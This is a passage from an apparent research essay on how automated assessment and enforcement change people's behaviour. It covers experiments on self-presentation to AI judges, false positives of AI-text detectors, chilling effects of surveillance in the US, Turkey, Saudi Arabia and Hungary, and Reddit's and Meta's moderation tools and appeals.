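*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants. People who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor.

In one experiment, 1,789 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, applied for a place in an exclusive research pool. The researchers told them, truthfully, that admission depended on a ranking task. They told some applicants that a "qualified algorithm" would assess them, and the others that a "qualified person" would. Everyone then ranked eight attributes by how well they described them. Four attributes were analytical and four were intuitive, and the researchers had checked beforehand that people found them about equally flattering.

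The researchers added up the ranks of the four analytical attributes. Someone who put them all first would score 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, and someone who put them all last would score 26. The median was 18 for people who expected a person to judge them and 16 for people who expected an algorithm. Moving one analytical attribute up past two intuitive ones would make that difference. The shift was small (r = 0.11, where 0 means no effect and 1 the largest possible) but very unlikely to be due to chance.

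The effects were larger when people imagined applying than when they actually applied. In a study of 513 people who imagined applying to a college, those who expected an AI to judge them rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59 out of 7) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). Each gap was a little over 0.4 standard deviations. The gap was 0.25 standard deviations among 278 people who applied for one of two real event-planning jobs on the freelancing site Upwork. The researchers couldn't fully randomize who saw which job, and most invited freelancers never applied, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

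People also polish their self-descriptions for human judges. In another study, people who described themselves without being assessed averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for those who expected a human to assess them and 5.85 for those who expected an AI.

### Changing what people believe about AI

Goergen and colleagues thought people were acting on the belief that AI values analysis over intuition. In the college study, participants held that belief, and those who held it more strongly shifted more. This was only a correlation, so the researchers ran two more experiments in which they tried to change the belief.

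In the first experiment, a third group had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. In the second, the third group had to give a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. A separate experiment tested a common hiring process in which an AI handles the first stages and a human makes the final decision. All the experiments used the same ranking task, so a lower median means that participants described themselves as more analytical.

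| Third group | People | Expected a human | Expected an AI | Third group's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned their own expectations | 2,321 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Explained why AI might value intuition | 2,370 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Expected an AI first, then a human | 2,330 | 20 | 18 | 19 |

Questioning the belief removed the effect, which is good evidence that the belief causes it. The second experiment is less convincing, because asking people to argue that an algorithm values intuition comes close to telling them what to write. Adding a human decision-maker roughly halved the effect.

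### The candidates selected only under AI

Goergen and colleagues also report that 27 percent of participants would have been selected for a job only if an AI assessed them. This figure comes from a simulation. Participants in one study rated their own analytical approach twice, at least four days apart, and some of them expected a human assessor one time and an AI the other. The researchers then imagined an employer who accepts anyone scoring above 6 out of 7.

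People who rated themselves for both judges averaged 5.52 for the human and 6.00 for the AI, so a modest shift moves many people across a cutoff of 6. Other cutoffs gave similar patterns. But the 27 percent doesn't subtract people who would have been selected only by a human, and some people's answers would have changed between the two surveys anyway.

A real employer also has a limited number of jobs. If an AI assesses all the applicants and they all raise their scores by half a point, the employer can raise the cutoff and hire the same people. Different people get hired only if some applicants adjust more than others. That seems likely, since younger people adjusted more, but the simulation doesn't show how many real jobs would go to someone else.

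### Writing captions for ChatGPT

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) measured work instead of self-descriptions. They asked 208 people on Prolific to describe 20 everyday photographs in 150 to 400 characters each. They told participants that the judge would look for interesting, effortful and accurate captions. Participants got $8 for taking part and $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30 percent for its picture. The researchers randomly assigned 103 people to a human judge and 105 to ChatGPT. Because the share of winners was fixed, expecting a lenient judge gave no one a reason to relax.

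ChatGPT and three graduate students later scored every caption out of 9, whichever judge its writer had expected.

| Average per caption | Expected a human | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Seconds spent | 94 | 85 |
| Share containing pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Score from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Score from the graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

The graduate students slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT, mainly because those were longer and more often pasted. Among captions of equal length, both kinds of grader preferred the ones written for a human, by 12 to 21 percent of a standard deviation. That comparison is less reliable than the raw averages, because who people expected to judge them also affected how much they wrote.

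The doubling of pasted text also depends on a small number of workers. Twenty-six workers pasted in at least 18 of the 20 rounds and accounted for over 70 percent of all the pasting. Having about ten more of these workers in the ChatGPT group than in the comparison group would be enough to produce the whole difference.

Both research teams found that people behave differently for an AI judge, and both seem to find that people put in less effort. In an exploratory measure, Goergen and colleagues' participants said they would put less effort into a task for an AI, and Almog and colleagues' workers spent less time. But Almog and colleagues don't attribute their results to a belief that AI is analytical. Their workers said a high score from a human made them happier than one from ChatGPT (4.41 against 4.09 out of 5), so pride may have played a part. Almog and colleagues also suspect that workers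 kept captions short because they thought humans liked concise writing. If so, the workers were wrong, because the human graders rewarded extra length about twice as much as ChatGPT did.

### A rule nobody announced

Studies of assessment are a weaker test of chilling effects than studies of enforcement. An applicant has to describe herself somehow, and calling herself analytical doesn't stop her from using her intuition at work. She is also competing for something she doesn't have yet, whereas enforcement threatens to take away money, an account or a degree. Participants in the ranking experiment could lose, at most, a place in a research pool. These studies therefore can't show how much lawful behavior people would give up to avoid a penalty.

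These studies show anticipatory compliance unusually clearly. Participants adjusted their behavior even though nobody told them that the algorithm preferred analytical people or corrected them for being intuitive. Something similar may happen in real hiring. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 people who had applied for jobs through a company's assessment games. The more strongly applicants suspected that an algorithm was assessing them, the more they said they had adjusted their behavior, though the link was weak (r = 0.12). The company's software didn't use AI, according to the Rotterdam School of Management (2025).

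### How often detectors flag honest writers

Students face penalties when a university uses software to detect AI-written text. Schools use this software too, and Fortune (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey of US public school teachers of sixth to twelfth grade, 43 percent said they used it regularly.

Some AI detectors measure how predictable a text's words are, because AI tends to choose more predictable words than people do. Others are neural networks trained on examples of human and AI writing. In a 2023 study, seven early detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 percent of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, as Schnell recounts in *Who Wrote This?* (2026). The best commercial tools now do far better, though people still quote that figure.

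The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial AI-text detectors in June 2026 on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4 percent, and 16 of those were fiction. These passages came from well-known writers, who may not write like students.

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used essays from real applicants to an American master's program. Among people who applied before ChatGPT was available, the AI detector GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8 percent, and another detector, Pangram, did so for 0.3 percent. Each applicant had submitted about five essays, so the rate per essay was lower. The researchers found no sign that international applicants got more false positives. However, they had chosen the strictest settings because looser ones made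 more errors.

Other detectors remain very unreliable. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. Their false positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Professional human editing raised one detector's rate from 25.2 to 31.6 percent and lowered another's from 16.7 to 7.6 percent. So a student who rewrites her essay to sound more human can't know whether this helps unless she knows which detector her university uses.

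If 10,000 honest students each submit one essay, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent will flag 100 of them. At a rate of 0.1 percent, it will flag ten.

Suppose AI wrote 2,000 of 10,000 essays, and a detector catches 90 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of the student-written ones. It flags 1,800 AI-written essays and 80 student-written ones, so about 4 percent of its flags are wrong. If AI wrote only 200 of the essays, the detector flags 180 of them and 98 student-written ones, so about 35 percent of its flags are wrong. A flag is therefore much weaker evidence of cheating in a class where few students cheat.

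If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of honest essays, a student who submits 40 honest essays has a 33 percent chance of being flagged at least once, assuming the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a student's style stays much the same from one essay to the next. The detector might flag a few honest students repeatedly and never flag most of the others.

### Writing so as not to look like a machine

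Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) surveyed 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates for *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*. Fear of being accused of cheating was among the most common reasons for using AI less. The Star's *AI use by undergraduate students is nearly universal, survey suggests* (2026) puts the share who gave this reason at 42 percent. But the fear had declined since the previous year, and 94 percent of students had used generative AI for assessed work.

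The survey answers mix deterrence with a chilling effect on permitted uses. A frightened student may stop letting ChatGPT write her essays, but she may also stop asking it to explain concepts, which her university allows. The survey doesn't show how many students stopped doing either, but 61 percent had used AI to explain concepts, so fear hasn't made that use rare.

Some students who don't use AI worry as well. One respondent quoted by The Decoder described "constant worry that my work will flag AI detection" despite never having used AI. In The Cord's *AI Suspicion Shapes Student Writing Habits at Laurier University*, an archaeology student at the Canadian university said she likes semicolons but wondered how much longer she would feel comfortable using them. A school student says in a GovTech article that most classmates run their own work through AI checkers, and that students around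 the country avoid sophisticated sentences and write below their ability.

Student Voice AI's *AI detectors can turn academic integrity into a student trust problem* summarizes a study of six non-native English speakers writing theses in Indonesia, who began adjusting their behavior before anyone had accused them. The study and a few newspaper interviews show that some honest students simplify their prose, but not how common this is. No survey cited here compares students' writing before and after their university adopted a detector.

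Many of the habits students adopt to protect themselves from accusations of AI use take time without changing the essay. A student at the University of Houston-Downtown handed in a 15-page PDF of time-stamped screenshots to prove she had done her own work, and others record their screens as they write, according to YPulse (2025). The Texas A&M University Writing Center's *Protecting Against Accusations of Inappropriate AI Use* advises students to keep their notes and drafts. Detectors have also led some students to start using AI. TechSpot's *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans* describes a student who had always written her own work but began running her drafts through AI tools to see whether they would look suspicious.

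For *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write short opinion pieces with a chatbot's help and warned 12 of them that a detector would scan the result. The warning hardly affected how much they copied. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy of a chatbot's answer, the warned writers averaged 0.953 and the others 0.978. When 251 judges compared pairs of texts, they picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54 percent of the time, slightly more often than chance. But the roughly 2,000 comparisons involved only 41 texts, so a few unusual texts could have caused the difference. The writers also faced no penalty and had permission to use the chatbot, so they had little reason to hide that they had used it.

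### Reasons to keep detectors and reasons to drop them

A ban may not deter many people if nobody checks for compliance. The master's program that Isley and colleagues studied made applicants sign a statement that they hadn't used generative AI, but it didn't screen the essays. In 2025, 56 percent of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified as mainly AI-written.

Readers also act on their own suspicions without software. Isley and colleagues gave five admissions officers a set of essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. When an officer thought an essay was probably AI-written, GPTZero classified it as human about a third of the time. Officers gave suspected essays lower ratings even after the researchers adjusted for quality and for whether AI had written them. An honest applicant whose writing sounds like ChatGPT can therefore get a lower rating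 even when no one uses a detector, and she has no chance to respond because no one accuses her.

Detection can also deter cheating. Tabach cites a study of medical students in which plagiarism fell from 21 to 2 percent after their school introduced plagiarism software and penalties. Those students knew what to avoid because copying is easy to recognize, but a student who writes her own essay can't tell which of her sentences will look AI-generated.

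Vanderbilt University switched off the AI detector from the plagiarism-software company Turnitin in August 2023. According to *DoPE* (2026), a paper on cheating-resistant assignments, the university reasoned that a 1 percent error rate would produce about 750 wrongful accusations across 75,000 papers a year. That assumes all the papers are honest and every flag becomes an accusation. Detectors have since become more accurate on purely human text, which weakens the argument, but *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that commercial detectors often flag students who only polish their writing with AI as well as those who have it write everything. Where a university permits polishing, a flag for polishing is a false positive even though the software detected AI correctly.

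Detectors also miss some AI-written text. When Epoch AI had models imitate a particular author's style, the three tools missed 10 to 18 percent of the passages. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) still favors using detectors responsibly, alongside other evidence such as keystroke logs, over banning them. An academic told Times Higher Education that most universities' guidelines already say a score alone doesn't prove misconduct (*‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*).

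One instructor tried strict enforcement and describes the result in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*. He used the AI detector Pangram to check samples of his students' reading responses. It flagged none of the 278 responses from before ChatGPT as AI-written, but 42 percent of those from fall 2025. The next semester he told students that he was checking every response and would give AI-written ones a zero, and he required them to link to their drafts. The share flagged fell to 6 percent.

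He doesn't know how many students stopped using AI and how many got better at hiding it. More students than ever before also dropped his courses in the first week, so some of the AI use may have moved to other classes. His teaching evaluations were his lowest since at least 2019. He now plans to replace the polished reading responses with short questions and in-class quizzes, so even students who never used AI will get less writing practice.

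## Political reading and speech under state monitoring

People who read or post about politics rarely know what their government collects or what it would do with it, unlike students, who usually know which essays their university will check. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents showed that the agency was collecting internet communications on a huge scale. According to a later lawsuit, one NSA program searched nearly all international text messages passing through the United States for tens of thousands of terms.

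### Terrorism articles on Wikipedia

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) used the disclosures as a natural experiment to test whether people then read less about terrorism on Wikipedia. Penney selected 48 articles, including "dirty bomb," "suicide attack" and "nuclear enrichment," that matched the terrorism keywords the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He didn't assume that readers knew about the list. The articles drew more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

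Penney also asked 415 people online how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring online activity. Their answers averaged 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), so they leaned slightly against avoiding the topics.

Average monthly views fell 19 percent, from 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterward. To separate a sudden drop from a gradual decline, Penney fitted one straight line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after. The gap between the lines in June measures the immediate change.

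| Articles | Immediate change in monthly views | Trend afterward |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | −853,586 | Still rising |
| The same without "Hamas" | −540,318 | Falling |
| The 31 most privacy-sensitive | −262,075 | Falling |
| 25 on security agencies, for comparison | −1,099 (not significant) | Rising slightly (not significant) |

The immediate drop was almost 30 percent for all the terrorism articles and just under 20 percent without the article "Hamas." That article had two very large spikes during fighting in Gaza, one of them in July 2014, near the end of the data. Excluding it is reasonable, but the long-term decline in the full set appears only when it is excluded.

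The size of any lasting effect also depends on what would have happened without Snowden's disclosures. With "Hamas" excluded, views had been rising by about 30,000 a month and then began falling by about 33,000 a month. A year later, they would be about 1.3 million below the old trend. More than half of that gap comes from the change in slope, and that part assumes that interest in these topics would otherwise have kept growing.

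Penney found no evidence that anyone had been in legal trouble for reading Wikipedia, before or after the disclosures. He concludes that fear of prosecution can't fully explain the drop, and that readers may also have feared a loss of privacy or being labeled as deviant. Common Dreams' *Snowden Revelations Led to 'Chilling Effect' on Pursuit of Knowledge* (2016) reports that he had expected traffic to recover as people realized that nobody was going to jail for reading an encyclopedia. But a lack of arrests does little to reassure readers who worry about ending up on a secret list.

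### Searches on Google

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) had already looked for a similar reaction on Google. They tracked 282 search terms in eleven countries, and independent raters judged how sensitive each term was.

Searches for terms that raters thought could get them into trouble with the government fell significantly in the United States and elsewhere, according to Priceonomics. Searches that might cause trouble with a friend fell significantly only outside the United States. This suggests that Americans were thinking about the government in particular, not just about privacy. Tucker said she hadn't expected to find any effect.

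Google's data can't show how many searches people gave up, because the company publishes each term's relative popularity on a scale from 0 to 100. Penney notes that some people may also have switched to another search engine, which would be displacement. The data ended in December 2013, so they can't show whether the change lasted. Penney also cites contrary evidence that people immediately changed their searches on Microsoft's Bing and their use of the privacy browser Tor, but that these changes "faded quickly."

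### What else could explain the drop

In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, Penney recounts serving as an unpaid expert witness for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, in its lawsuit against the NSA. The Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, at $560 an hour to review Penney's work. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he called Penney's method "deeply flawed" and denied that there had been an abrupt drop in June. Penney defended his method point by point in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019).

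One objection is that views of terrorism-related pages would have fallen even without Snowden's disclosures, as interest in the Boston Marathon bombing faded. The bombing took place in April 2013, two months before the disclosures. Views of "jihad" more than doubled around that time. Views of "ammonium nitrate," a chemical used in some explosives, reached 138,363 in April, compared with an average of 49,316 in March and May.

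Penney replied that the later fall was much bigger. Excluding the "Hamas" article, total views fell by about 9 percent between April and May, but by 27 percent from the beginning of June to the end of July. He also showed that views of the articles raters found most sensitive had dropped sharply. But the four most sensitive were "improvised explosive device," "dirty bomb," "car bomb" and "ammonium nitrate." People are likely to read about bombs after a bombing, so a steep fall in views of those articles fits both explanations.

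Salzberg also objected that Penney had set his model to test for a break in the trend in June. If views mostly rose before June and mostly fell after it, the model will show a change in June even if the decline began earlier. When Salzberg moved the break to April or May, the model showed a significant change there too.

Penney then tested whether June fitted better than March, April or May. He left out one month's data at a time, used the rest to predict it, and compared the errors. June did better in 46 of 48 tests and came close in the other two. Leaving out "jihad" and "ammonium nitrate" didn't change this result. June is therefore a better guess than the spring months, but many of the tests reused the same articles, so they amount to far fewer than 46 independent confirmations. Penney also didn't report testing July or August, which would have shown whether the fit got worse again after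 the disclosures.

Some of Salzberg's other arguments are weaker. He pointed out that traffic to 35 of the 48 articles peaked before May 2013, and to only two in May. But a single news story can determine an article's busiest month, and people can start avoiding the article in June regardless of when it peaked. He also objected that half of the monthly totals fell outside the 95 percent confidence band around Penney's lines. Such a band normally shows how uncertain the line itself is, and isn't meant to contain 95 percent of the monthly totals.

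The time of year is a more serious problem. Salzberg found that people read these articles significantly less in summer. Six of the 15 months from June 2013 onward were summer months, compared with three of the 17 before, and Penney did not adjust for this in his model. He saw no reason for interest in terrorism to be seasonal, and noted that article views were most consistently low from December 2013 to August 2014, which summer can't explain. But summer could still account for part of the immediate drop.

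The choice of articles raises doubts mainly about the later decline. The keywords came from a 2011 list, and public interest shifts over time. The list included al-Qaeda but not the Islamic State, whose article later averaged more than 600,000 views a month. Penney replied that picking topics himself would have risked bias, and that Salzberg had no evidence that the keywords were outdated. A fixed list protects well against choosing articles that fit the theory. But declining interest would probably produce a gradual fall in views, which is what Penney found after June.

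The comparison articles are weaker controls than they seem. Before the disclosures, views of the terrorism articles were rising, while views of the security articles were flat. Views of Penney's later comparison groups, 34 articles on infrastructure and 26 popular ones, weren't rising either. Whatever had been drawing more readers to the terrorism articles could therefore have stopped without affecting the others. Penney answered that perfectly matched groups are rarely available, and that people interested in national security would probably read both the terrorism and the security articles.

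He also counted only views on desktop computers. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017) points out that readers were gradually switching to phones. This could have contributed to the long decline, but it is unlikely to have caused a sudden drop. Salzberg found that by 2015 views of the terrorism articles had returned to about their earlier peak, but his later figures included phones, so they don't establish that readership recovered.

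There is therefore suggestive evidence of a chilling effect in the summer of 2013, but only weak evidence that it lasted. Survey data offer some support for the initial effect. In October 2013, 16 percent of 520 American writers told the writers' group PEN America that they had avoided searches or websites on controversial topics, a figure Penney cites in his reply. But writers who answer a survey about surveillance may be more worried about it than most people.

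### A threat in Turkey and arrests in Saudi Arabia

In July 2020, Turkey amended its internet law to cover social media platforms for the first time, according to İFÖD's *Social Network Providers, Representatives and the Legal Framework*. Platforms that people in Turkey access more than a million times a day must appoint a local representative and answer complaints about privacy and personal rights within 48 hours, according to ITIF's *Turkey’s Content Moderation Regulation* (2025). The government could also ask these platforms for user data, so critics had reason to fear that a platform would identify them.

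In *Legal Threats and Online Dissent*, Magesan, Morales and Muço (2026) used 7 million posts from more than 700 Twitter accounts to study how users responded to the law. They defined dissenters as people who had publicly criticized the law when the government announced it. They compared dissenters, before and after the law took effect, with groups it was unlikely to affect, such as celebrities.

Dissenters and political exiles posted 15 to 20 percent fewer tweets after the law took effect, and engagement with their posts fell sharply. The platforms had done little to comply, so the researchers attribute the change to an expectation of enforcement. The effect disappeared over the longer run.

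As with the copyright notices, some of the fall may be the end of a busy spell, since the researchers picked dissenters who were speaking out at the time. The decline among exiles is harder to explain this way if the researchers didn't choose them for criticizing the law. Some of the missing tweets may have been illegal in Turkey, where insulting the president is a crime, so the result probably mixes deterrence from illegal speech with a chilling effect on legal speech.

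The recovery probably occurred because users felt less at risk as they saw over time that the platforms weren't handing over data on a large scale. Wikipedia's readers had no comparable way to find out whether the NSA had noticed them.

In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (2020), Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel used more than 300 million tweets and Google search data from 2010 to 2017 to study what happened after Saudi Arabia imprisoned well-known critics. The imprisoned critics dissented less online afterward, but their followers dissented more, including by criticizing the royal family and calling for regime change. Other prominent Saudis did not fall silent.

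A critic who has been imprisoned knows that the threat to her is real, but her followers may conclude that the government mainly goes after famous people. The arrests also drew attention to the prisoners and their causes, which gave followers more to be angry about. Dissent can increase among followers as a group even if some of them are frightened into posting less. If 900 of 1,000 followers each post one fewer critical tweet and the other 100 each post 20 more, the total rises by 1,100.

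### Foreign students in the United States

In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students. The department would cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas or other groups the United States considers terrorist. Officials called the effort "Catch and Revoke." The software's criteria and error rate were not public, so students who had posted about the war in Gaza had to guess how it would classify their posts.

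Court testimony has revealed more about the human analysts than about the AI. In *AAUP v. Rubio*, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued over the arrest and attempted deportation of pro-Palestinian students and scholars. At the trial in July 2025, Peter Hatch, a Homeland Security official, testified that his analysts had reviewed more than 5,000 names. Most came from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of hatred of Israel or Jews. The analysts wrote reports on roughly 100 to 200 of the people named.

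A better-documented automated check used crime data rather than posts. In the spring of 2025, officials ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI crime database and got about 6,400 matches, or 0.5 percent. The government then terminated the records of thousands of students, which put their right to stay in doubt. Some had faced only a minor charge that a court later dismissed. After dozens of lawsuits, the government began restoring the records in April.

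The State Department said in August 2025 that it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas that year. It said about 4,000 of these students had broken the law, and 200 to 300 had lost their visas for supporting terrorism. By January 2026, it put the total at about 8,000. It didn't say how many of these cases began with software flagging a post, or how often the software was wrong.

If all 300 terrorism cases had come from the same 1.3 million students, the chance of losing a visa on this ground would have been about one in 4,300. The risk would be much higher for someone who had led a protest and close to zero for someone who never mentioned politics. But a student who loses her visa may also lose her degree, her job and her home, so even a small risk could outweigh the value of a post.

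In the AAUP case, Nadje Al-Ali, a German professor at Brown University and a permanent US resident, testified that after the arrests she canceled research travel to Iraq and Lebanon and stayed away from protests. She also abandoned an article that would have criticized Hamas from a feminist point of view. The government was hardly trying to stop criticism of Hamas, so the abandoned article is an unusually clear example of a chilling effect. But she was reacting to arrests, not specifically to AI.

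In October 2025, three unions brought a separate case, *UAW v. Department of State*, against the surveillance itself. One of them, the United Auto Workers (UAW), represents many graduate students. The unions had surveyed their members, and among respondents who knew about the program, more than 60 percent from the UAW and more than 30 percent from the Communications Workers of America said they had changed what they did on social media.

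These figures can't show how many foreign students censor themselves. Members chose whether to answer, and those who had deleted posts had more reason to answer than those who had given the matter little thought. The percentages also leave out everyone who hadn't heard of the program. The unions collected the answers for a lawsuit that depended on showing harm.

In the AAUP case, Judge William Young ruled on September 30, 2025, that officials had violated the First Amendment and had intended to chill noncitizens' speech. He rejected the government's argument that it had no policy of deporting people for their opinions and was only enforcing immigration law. In January 2026, he limited the remedy to members of the two associations, so a student who belongs to neither isn't protected. If the government changes a qualifying member's immigration status, the court will presume retaliation unless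 the government can show a legitimate reason. The ruling doesn't settle how accurate the AI is, which matters more to the unions' case.

### The Budapest Pride march

Hungary's parliament passed a law in March 2025 that allowed the police to ban Pride marches, and the police banned the one in Budapest that June. Anyone who attended risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and the law allowed the police to identify people with face recognition. Between 100,000 and 200,000 people still marched on June 28, compared with a previous record of about 35,000.

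A large crowd can lower each protester's risk of being fined. Suppose the police have enough staff to process 2,000 fines of €500. Everyone in a march of 2,000 can expect to be fined, but in a march of 100,000 each person's chance falls to 2 percent and the expected penalty to €10. Face recognition weakens this protection because software can compare thousands of faces quickly. But officials still have to check the matches, issue the fines and deal with appeals, and fining 100,000 voters would be politically risky.

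The size of the fine probably mattered too. Many people can afford to lose €500 for a cause they care about, and others can help those who can't pay. A foreign student facing deportation can't split that penalty with her friends. In the terms of Daymude and colleagues' model, the fine was too small to deter people who were bold enough.

The ban also gave people a new reason to march, since even someone who had never been interested in Pride could now go to defend the right to assemble. Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, had declared the march a city event that didn't need police permission, so some people may have thought it was legal. It is therefore hard to tell whether anyone who stayed home was deterred from breaking the law or scared away from a march they believed was legal.

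Record attendance can hide the absence of people who were afraid to come. If fear had kept away 10,000 of the usual 35,000 marchers, 100,000 newcomers would have more than replaced them. Those who stayed home might have included teachers worried about their jobs and gay people whose families didn't know they were gay. Researchers could check for this by surveying people who had marched in earlier years.

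In July, the police announced they would not fine the marchers, because conflicting statements had left people unsure whether the event was legal. But prosecutors charged Karácsony in January 2026 for helping to organize it.

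## Whether clearer rules, appeals and looser enforcement reduce the effect

Platforms and lawmakers have tried to make automated enforcement less burdensome by explaining rules earlier, letting people appeal and removing less content. Few studies have measured what people do after these changes, so it is usually unclear whether lawful behavior returns. The best of these studies is an experiment on Reddit.

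### Advice while writing

Reddit's Post Guidance feature checks a post while the user is writing it. On the subreddit r/AskReddit, every title must end with a question mark. A user who leaves it out sees a message explaining the rule and can't submit the post until she adds it.

In *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2025), Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues tested the feature in 33 subreddits in the summer of 2023. Two of the four researchers worked at Reddit. The team enrolled 97,616 people when they opened the post-writing page on a desktop computer, randomly gave about half of them the guidance, and followed each person for 28 days.

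| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 48,793 | 48,823 |
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |

People with guidance submitted 13 percent fewer posts, and the share removed fell from 56.5 to 47.3 percent. The number of posts that stayed up rose by an estimated 5.8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.6 to 11.2, so the gain could be very small. The clearest change was in removals by AutoModerator, a bot that applies rules written by each subreddit's moderators. It removed 35 percent fewer posts and comments by people with guidance.

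Most of the almost 7,000 missing posts were probably ones that moderators would have removed, since the number that survived went up. A platform that counted only submissions would miss that increase and might suspect a chilling effect. Even so, people may have given up some acceptable posts. If guidance led users to fix 2,000 posts and abandon 700 acceptable ones, the number of surviving posts would still rise by 1,300. Some subreddits warned users that tech support was off limits whenever they typed words related to it, so people who weren't asking for tech support would also have seen the warning. To find out how many acceptable posts were lost, moderators would have to judge a sample of abandoned drafts.

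Guidance didn't make people more active in the subreddit, although the researchers had expected it to. Users with guidance visited on 1.4 percent fewer days (the interval runs from a 2.9 percent fall to a 0.1 percent rise), and they voted and contributed about as often as those without it. Among people who submitted at least one post, those with guidance were active on 14 percent more days, but that comparison is less trustworthy because guidance may have put off casual users and left the keener ones.

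Newcomers benefited no more from the guidance than people who already visited the subreddit, which is odd if guidance works mainly by teaching people rules they don't know. Subreddits that had relied heavily on AutoModerator benefited more, perhaps because their rules were easier to turn into guidance.

Meta similarly alerts people who are about to post something its software flags as a likely violation. More than 100 million pieces of content triggered the alert in 12 weeks of 2023, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. That figure doesn't measure how many people reworded their posts, gave up or posted them anyway.

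### Reasons after a removal

Explaining a rule after a removal may help too. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analyzed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from people.

Moderators chose which removals to explain, though, and they may have given explanations more often to users who seemed willing to learn. Fewer later removals could also mean that people were posting less. Zhou and colleagues later found that users cut their posting more after messages from shared moderator accounts than after messages from bots, which suggests that the sender or the type of case matters as well as the explanation.

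Some users also learn that their post was removed only when they receive an explanation. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that Reddit users often don't notice when a post is removed and may carry on as if it had been published successfully. Telling them is fairer, but it may make them less active.

### The right to reasons and an appeal

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post, reduces its visibility or suspends an account because of it must generally give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must name the law or platform rule, describe the facts, disclose any use of automation and explain how to challenge the decision. Except on the smallest platforms, users then have at least six months to complain for free, and the platform can't rely on software alone to decide the complaint. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside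 body, whose decision isn't binding, or go to court.

An appeal can make lawful posting less risky. In the earlier example, with 10 percent false positives and a penalty of 100, an author gave up any permitted post worth less than 10 to her. Suppose she can now appeal, which cancels the penalty nine times in ten but takes effort she counts as a loss of 20. Her average loss from a wrongful flag falls from 100 to 30, so she gives up only posts worth less than 3. But if she doesn't know about the appeal, or thinks appeals never succeed, she will be as cautious as before.

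Some appeals processes have deserved little trust. During the war in Gaza, Meta's software removed a video of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital and then rejected the user's appeal, without human review either time. The Oversight Board overturned the decision.

The Board also persuaded Meta to let people who appeal explain what they had meant. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals for hate speech, and eight in ten people who appealed used the new option. A fifth of those users said they were raising awareness, and a third said they were joking. The Board doesn't report how often these appeals succeeded or how many of the users kept posting about the same subjects.

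The success rate of appeals is easy to misread. A reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of forbidden images, and Meta's software removed copies of it wherever it found them. Of 215 appeals, 98 percent succeeded. All of these cases came from one mistake, so the figure doesn't mean that 98 percent of Meta's removals were wrong.

Even without such a cluster, people who appeal differ from people who don't. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 500 of them by mistake. Half of the wronged authors appeal, and so do 1 percent of the others. If reviewers always decide correctly, 250 of 345 appeals succeed, or 72 percent, although only 5 percent of the removals were wrong. The success rate can also understate the error rate. If 2,000 removals were wrong and 5 percent of those authors appealed, compared with 10 percent of the rule-breakers, 11 percent of appeals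 would succeed, although 20 percent of the removals were wrong. The platform would have to recheck a random sample of all its removals to learn the error rate.

Better software can prevent some mistakes before anyone has to appeal. Instagram once removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples, even though the rules allowed them for medical purposes. Meta then improved how its software reads text in pictures. In 30 days of early 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 pieces of content that the software would previously have removed. That should reassure someone like the nurse with the wound photograph, provided she hears about it. Nobody seems to have checked whether people now post more medical pictures.

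### New rights for platform workers

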